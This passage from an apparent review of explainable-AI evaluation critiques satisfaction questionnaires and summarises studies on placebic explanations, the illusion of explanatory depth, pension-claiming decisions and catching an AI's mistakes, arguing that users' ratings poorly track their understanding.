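This is much better evidence than a comparison of eight people, although Wijekoon and colleagues probably overstate the size of the effect. They report a difference of 1.76 standard deviations. With a difference that large, a simple classifier should be able to tell which version someone saw about 81% of the time, but theirs was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The *p*-value from their *t*-test also implies a smaller difference, of about 0.8 standard deviations. That is still a large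 effect, and very unlikely to be due to chance with this many people.

The scale has an alpha of 0.96, but much of this comes from its length. If the items vary about equally, that alpha implies an average correlation of 0.55 between them. The satisfaction scale in the well-being study has an alpha of 0.91, which implies nearly the same average correlation, 0.56, so its alpha is lower because it has fewer items.

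Wijekoon and colleagues also tested whether scores were stable. When 35 students filled in the scale again after four weeks, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.76. A factor analysis found one dominant factor, which supports using a single total.

The evidence for the four dimensions that Wijekoon and colleagues distinguish (learning, utility, fulfilment and engagement) is weaker. They require each item to have a *loading* (a measure of how strongly it reflects its dimension) of at least 0.5. But several loadings are above 1, which suggests that they are not standardized. If so, a fixed cut-off means little. Wijekoon and colleagues also don't report whether four factors fit the answers better than one.

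| | Explanation Satisfaction Scale | System Causability Scale | XEQ Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Experts who reviewed the items | 35 | None reported | 13 |
| People who tried the scale in the original paper | 8 | 1 | 238 |
| Cronbach's alpha in the original paper | 0.86 | Not reported | 0.96 |
| Repeat test | None reported | None reported | Correlation of 0.76 after four weeks |
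| Factor analysis | None reported | None reported | One dominant factor |

The XEQ item closest to transparency is about whether the experience improved the user's understanding of how the AI system works. It had the lowest correlation with the total score of all 18 items, at 0.62. The item on whether the experience answered all of the user's questions about the system had the highest, at 0.85. A correlation of 0.62 is still respectable, but people's overall ratings seem to have depended less on learning how the system works than on getting their questions answered. Researchers who use the scale to study transparency should report the item on understanding separately, because it contributes only one-eighteenth of the total.

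## Whether satisfied users understand the system

Even a reliable satisfaction scale is a poor proxy for transparency if people who feel that they understand a system are mistaken. Hoffman and colleagues expect felt and actual understanding to coincide. They hypothesize that good, satisfying explanations give users accurate mental models, which then lead to good performance and appropriate trust. Appropriate trust means relying on the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

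Strictly, their claim covers only explanations that are both good and satisfying. The false loan letter isn't a good explanation, so it wouldn't refute the claim however much the applicant liked it. But a researcher who reports only satisfaction scores needs the stronger claim that satisfied users understand the system better than dissatisfied ones.

To test whether satisfied users understand the system, researchers need a separate measure of the user's mental model. They can ask people to predict the system's output, to find mistakes planted in an explanation, or to explain the system in their own words. They can compare a user's explanation with an expert's. Hoffman and colleagues break an expert's account of cruise control into six statements, one of which is that the control unit calculates the car's speed, so a user's account that includes three of them would be 50% complete. They recommend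 using more than one method, because different methods can give different results. In one study they cite, people who drew better diagrams of a system did not predict its behaviour any better.

### Explanations that contain no information

Researchers test whether satisfaction depends on what an explanation contains by giving users placebic explanations, which have the form of an explanation but give no new information about the system. If satisfaction does depend on content, these explanations should satisfy hardly any users.

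The idea comes from a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, which Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) describe in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. A researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library's copying machine. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed without hearing a reason, 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a copying machine.

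Eiband and colleagues looked for the same effect with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people, all with a background in IT, used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wants to lose weight. Ten of them saw real explanations, for example, that the app uses her age, weight and height to calculate how many calories she needs. Ten saw placebic explanations, for example, that the app asks for these details because the algorithm needs them. The other ten saw none.

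Median ratings were the same for placebic and real explanations on six of eight questions about trust and understanding. On most questions, people who saw no explanations gave lower ratings. The app recommended a salad for lunch, despite the mother's tastes. Four people in each group that saw explanations chose the salad, but nobody in the group without explanations did.

With only ten people per group, Eiband and colleagues sensibly ran no significance tests. The medians may also obscure a difference, since six people given real explanations strongly agreed that these had made the app's workings more understandable, compared with two given placebic ones. The study suggests that people trust a system more with a placebic explanation than with none, but it doesn't show that they can't tell a placebic explanation from a real one.

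Other research suggests that users do respond to an explanation's content. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made less sense to humans. But a placebic explanation sounds reasonable, so users have less reason to object to it than to one that is visibly strange.

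### Choosing when to claim a pension

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared satisfaction and performance in a larger experiment. Americans can start claiming Social Security, the state pension, at any age from 62 to 70, and waiting increases their monthly payments. The 189 participants saw details of imaginary people, including how long each would live, and chose the claiming age that would bring each person the most money. An online calculator supplied the right answers, so participants' errors were also errors in predicting the calculator's output.

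Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the right ages after each one. One group of 63 also saw a useful explanation, for example that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Another 63 saw a placebic explanation, which only restated the answer, for example that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most benefits in the long run. The last 63 saw no explanation. All three groups then did ten more cases without explanations, for a bonus based on their accuracy.

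| Explanations during practice | Average error in practice (years) | Average error in the test (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 2.95 | 2.52 |
| None | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Placebic | 3.36 | 3.05 |

In the test, people who had seen useful explanations made clearly smaller errors than people who had seen placebic ones (p = 0.0025). Their advantage over people who had seen no explanations was less certain, as it was significant for bonus pay (p = 0.036) but not for the size of the errors (p = 0.073). People learned nothing measurable from placebic explanations, since their errors were within half a year of those of the group with no explanations. Even the useful explanations had a modest effect, and people who had seen them were still wrong by two and a half years on average.

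After the test, participants rated several statements from 1 to 7. Shymanski and colleagues checked whether the ratings of useful and placebic explanations differed. They also tested whether any difference was smaller than half a point, because failing to find a difference doesn't prove that two groups are equal. The differences in the table are calculated from their published test statistics.

| What people rated | Typical statement | How much higher the "useful" group's rating was | Evidence of a difference | Evidence of equality |
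|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the agent | They enjoyed the AI agent | About 0.05 points | None (p = 0.84) | Yes, just (p = 0.048) |
| Satisfaction with the practice | It prepared them well for the test | About 0.3 points | None (p = 0.45) | No (p = 0.25) |
| Explanatory power | The explanations helped them understand | About 0.4 points | Weak (p = 0.09) | No (p = 0.42) |

Shymanski and colleagues' summary, that users found the two kinds of explanation equally satisfying, is true only of satisfaction with the agent, and two of the three statements behind that rating are about enjoyment. Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as a feeling of understanding, which the statements on explanatory power measure more closely. On those statements, people may well have preferred the useful explanations. The difference was about 0.3 standard deviations, and an experiment of this size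 would detect a true difference that small only about four times in ten.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that enjoying an AI agent doesn't indicate that its explanations are useful, but much weaker evidence that people can't feel the difference between a useful explanation and an empty one.

People who gave higher ratings for explanatory power made smaller errors (a correlation of −0.32), as did people who were more satisfied with the practice (−0.39). These correlations may not show that satisfaction reflects understanding, because participants filled in the survey after the test, when they had already seen their error and bonus for every question. Shymanski and colleagues think that people were more satisfied because they had done well, whatever explanations they had seen. Ratings collected before the test would have been more informative, because participants would not yet have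 known their scores.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People can be confident that they understand something and be wrong. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices and natural phenomena, and then to explain how these things worked. Afterwards, people rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*.

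The illusion mainly affects knowledge of how things work. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, point out that adults judge their knowledge of facts, procedures and stories much more accurately. One suggested reason is that people who can name a device's parts assume they know how the parts work together. Another is that it is hard to tell when an explanation is complete. Someone who can explain only half of how a lock works may not notice that anything is missing, though they would notice immediately if they couldn't name the capital of Peru.

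Explanations of AI systems could easily produce the same illusion. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a random forest of 100 trees that used seven features to predict the risk that a borrower would miss a payment. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests in which colours showed how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the predicted risk, as calculated by SHAP. For example, having three or more dependents lowered one borrower's predicted risk by 7 percentage points.

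Chromik and colleagues ran the study with 107 people online and 40 whom a researcher supervised by video call. Participants explored the explanations, wrote their own account of how the model worked, answered eight questions about its predictions, and then saw how many they had got right. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage.

| When people rated their understanding | Online | Supervised |
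|---|---|---|
| Before seeing any explanations | 4.33 | Not asked |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing their own account | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After answering the eight questions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The online participants answered 2.66 of the eight questions correctly on average and the supervised ones 2.85, while guessing would give 1.86. Seeing these results sharply lowered people's ratings of their understanding. The online participants then rated it lower than before they saw any explanations. A researcher who had stopped after the second rating, as is usual in studies of satisfaction, would have reported that the explanations increased understanding.

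In the original study of the illusion, Rozenblit and Keil's participants lowered their ratings when they tried to explain something. Here only the supervised participants did so, perhaps because they put in more effort. They spent about 11 minutes on their accounts, compared with 7 minutes for the online participants. The online participants lowered their ratings significantly only when they saw their scores, and some of that drop may be disappointment at a low score on a hard test.

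The test also required more understanding than a middling rating implied. Chromik and colleagues told participants that a 4 meant understanding which features matter more than others, and that only a 7 meant understanding the effect of each value and how features interact. But six of the eight questions required people to place a borrower's predicted risk in the correct one of five bands, such as 21–40%. Someone could correctly rate their understanding a 4 and still get most of these wrong. The supervised participants had learned something about the model, because their answers were about one band out on average, whereas random guesses on the six borrowers would be about 1.7 bands out.

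The users probably overestimated their understanding because the explanations described one borrower at a time. Someone who reads that three dependents lowered one borrower's risk by 7 points will naturally expect three dependents to lower the next borrower's risk by the same amount. But in a random forest, the effect of one feature can depend on all the others, so an explanation may be clear and satisfying without helping much with the next case. This is a particular problem for the Explanation Satisfaction Scale because its first item is about understanding the system, and users may answer it after seeing explanations of only a few decisions.

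People would overestimate their understanding less if they rated it after taking a test, but a researcher who has the test results has little need for the ratings.

### Predicting the AI and making decisions with it

The last part of Hoffman and colleagues' hypothesis is that a better mental model leads to better performance and appropriate trust. They warn researchers against taking this for granted, and cite a study in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. Good performance therefore doesn't prove that someone understands a system. An experiment on nutrition suggests that understanding a system doesn't guarantee good performance either, and that users' preferences are a poor guide to how well they understand a system or perform with it.

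In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate. It explained half of its judgements with four photographs of meals it considered similar, and the other half with a list of the main ingredients it had recognized. The researchers regard the lists as rule-based explanations, because the reader applies general knowledge about ingredients to a particular plate. Some explanations exposed a mistake, such as one showing that the AI had mistaken apples and beets for avocados and bacon.

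In the first experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, a new group of 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with explanations, 19 saw recommendations without explanations, and 18 had no AI.

| Task | Result | Similar meals | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI | Preferred by | 62% | 38% |
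| | Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| | Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Judging the fat content | Preferred by | 37% | 63% |
| | Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| | Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| | Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preferences did not match their performance in either task. When they had to predict the AI, most preferred the similar meals, but they predicted equally well with the ingredient lists. When they had to make the decision themselves, most preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, but were much worse at catching the AI's mistakes with them (p = 0.01). They rated their understanding of the AI's recommendations about the same for both kinds of explanation (p = 0.51), so these ratings didn't reveal the problem. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

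The difference in catching mistakes would be easy to miss in an overall score. If the AI is wrong about a quarter of the meals, as it was in the first experiment, people would be right about 74% of the time when shown similar meals and 73% when shown ingredient lists, based on the figures in the table. The choice of explanation would matter much more if the AI were less accurate or if mistakes were especially harmful.

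Buçinca and colleagues suggest that preferences reversed because the tasks required different amounts of attention. People had to study the explanations to predict the AI's answers, and they found the ingredient lists more demanding. They could judge the fat content by skimming the explanation and accepting the recommendation, and a list of ingredients may then have looked like a sign of the AI's competence.

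A smaller study gives this idea some support. The researchers asked 11 people to think aloud while they made the same decisions, which probably made them pay more attention to the explanations. Eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had when predicting the AI.

Satisfaction scores may depend on what users were doing when they received the explanations. A lender could find that customers prefer one kind of letter explaining a loan refusal when a researcher asks them to study it, and another kind when they are deciding whether to appeal. The lender could not tell from either preference which letter helped customers understand the model.

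The experiments also cast doubt on using simulation to predict how well people will decide. People predicted the AI equally well with both kinds of explanation, but they were better at catching its mistakes with one kind. The comparison isn't exact, since different people did the two tasks and the explanations in the second task also stated the AI's recommendation. But the result fits the apartment experiments, in which the people who could best predict the model were no better at correcting its errors.

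Buçinca and colleagues conclude that researchers should test explanations on real decisions. That is good advice if the aim is to help people make better decisions, but asking people to predict what the model will do is the more direct test of transparency.

Users' trust can also go badly wrong when an explanation hides a fault. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people were almost ten times as likely to trust a biased model when they saw misleading explanations as when they saw ones that revealed the bias. The model was the same in both cases. (In the apartment study, too, people's stated confidence did not match how closely they followed the model.)

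### Why users' ratings still matter

People may ignore a transparent system if they dislike its explanations. Buçinca and colleagues accept that trust and preference may predict whether people intend to pay attention to an AI and follow its advice, and they recommend collecting ratings of both alongside measures of performance. Ratings can also reveal usability problems. In the experiments with alien rule sets, for instance, people's ratings largely followed how long they took to work through the rules.

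*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022) offers some evidence that ratings can also predict performance. In the study, 286 people answered 14 common-sense questions about imaginary people. A virtual agent gave them advice, which was wrong on five of the questions. Each participant saw one of seven kinds of explanation or none, then rated 30 statements from 1 to 7, such as whether they understood the agent's reasoning and whether they could apply it to new problems. Some of the statements drew on Hoffman and colleagues' work.

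People who gave higher ratings tended to trust the agent more, with a correlation of 0.56. They also tended to answer more questions correctly, but that correlation was only 0.15 (p = 0.01), so the ratings accounted for about 2% of the variation in people's accuracy rankings. With 286 people, even a relationship this weak can be statistically significant, but it is of little use for predicting how well a given person will do.

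The relationship may not come from the explanations either. As in the pension experiment, participants saw the right answer and their running score after every question before taking the final survey, so doing well may have made them feel better about the agent. Silva and colleagues say that they did not investigate cause and effect, but later write that explainability "significantly improves performance". They also randomly assigned people to different explanations, which was a fairer test of that claim, and found no significant difference in accuracy between any of the groups.

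The questionnaire also seems to measure something besides the explanations. On a scale from 30 to 210, people who saw no explanations gave an average score of 158, or more than 5 out of 7 per statement, even though many of the statements were about explanations. People who saw the agent's probability for each answer gave an average of 145. The people who saw no explanations may have been rating how sensible the agent's advice seemed.

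The study also could not test whether satisfied participants had formed an accurate mental model, because there was no AI system for them to understand. The researchers wrote the explanations and told participants that a different agent was advising them on each question. Accuracy in this study means answering common-sense questions correctly, which people can do without being able to predict what an agent will recommend.

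Silva and colleagues' results also complicate the argument about adoption. People who rated the agent as more explainable were no more likely to take its advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. They might still have been more willing to use the agent again, but the study didn't offer them that choice.

Satisfaction could even hinder understanding. Hoffman and colleagues warn that explanations can suppress curiosity and reinforce a flawed mental model, since people become curious when they notice a gap in what they know. The clear but false loan letter could easily do both.
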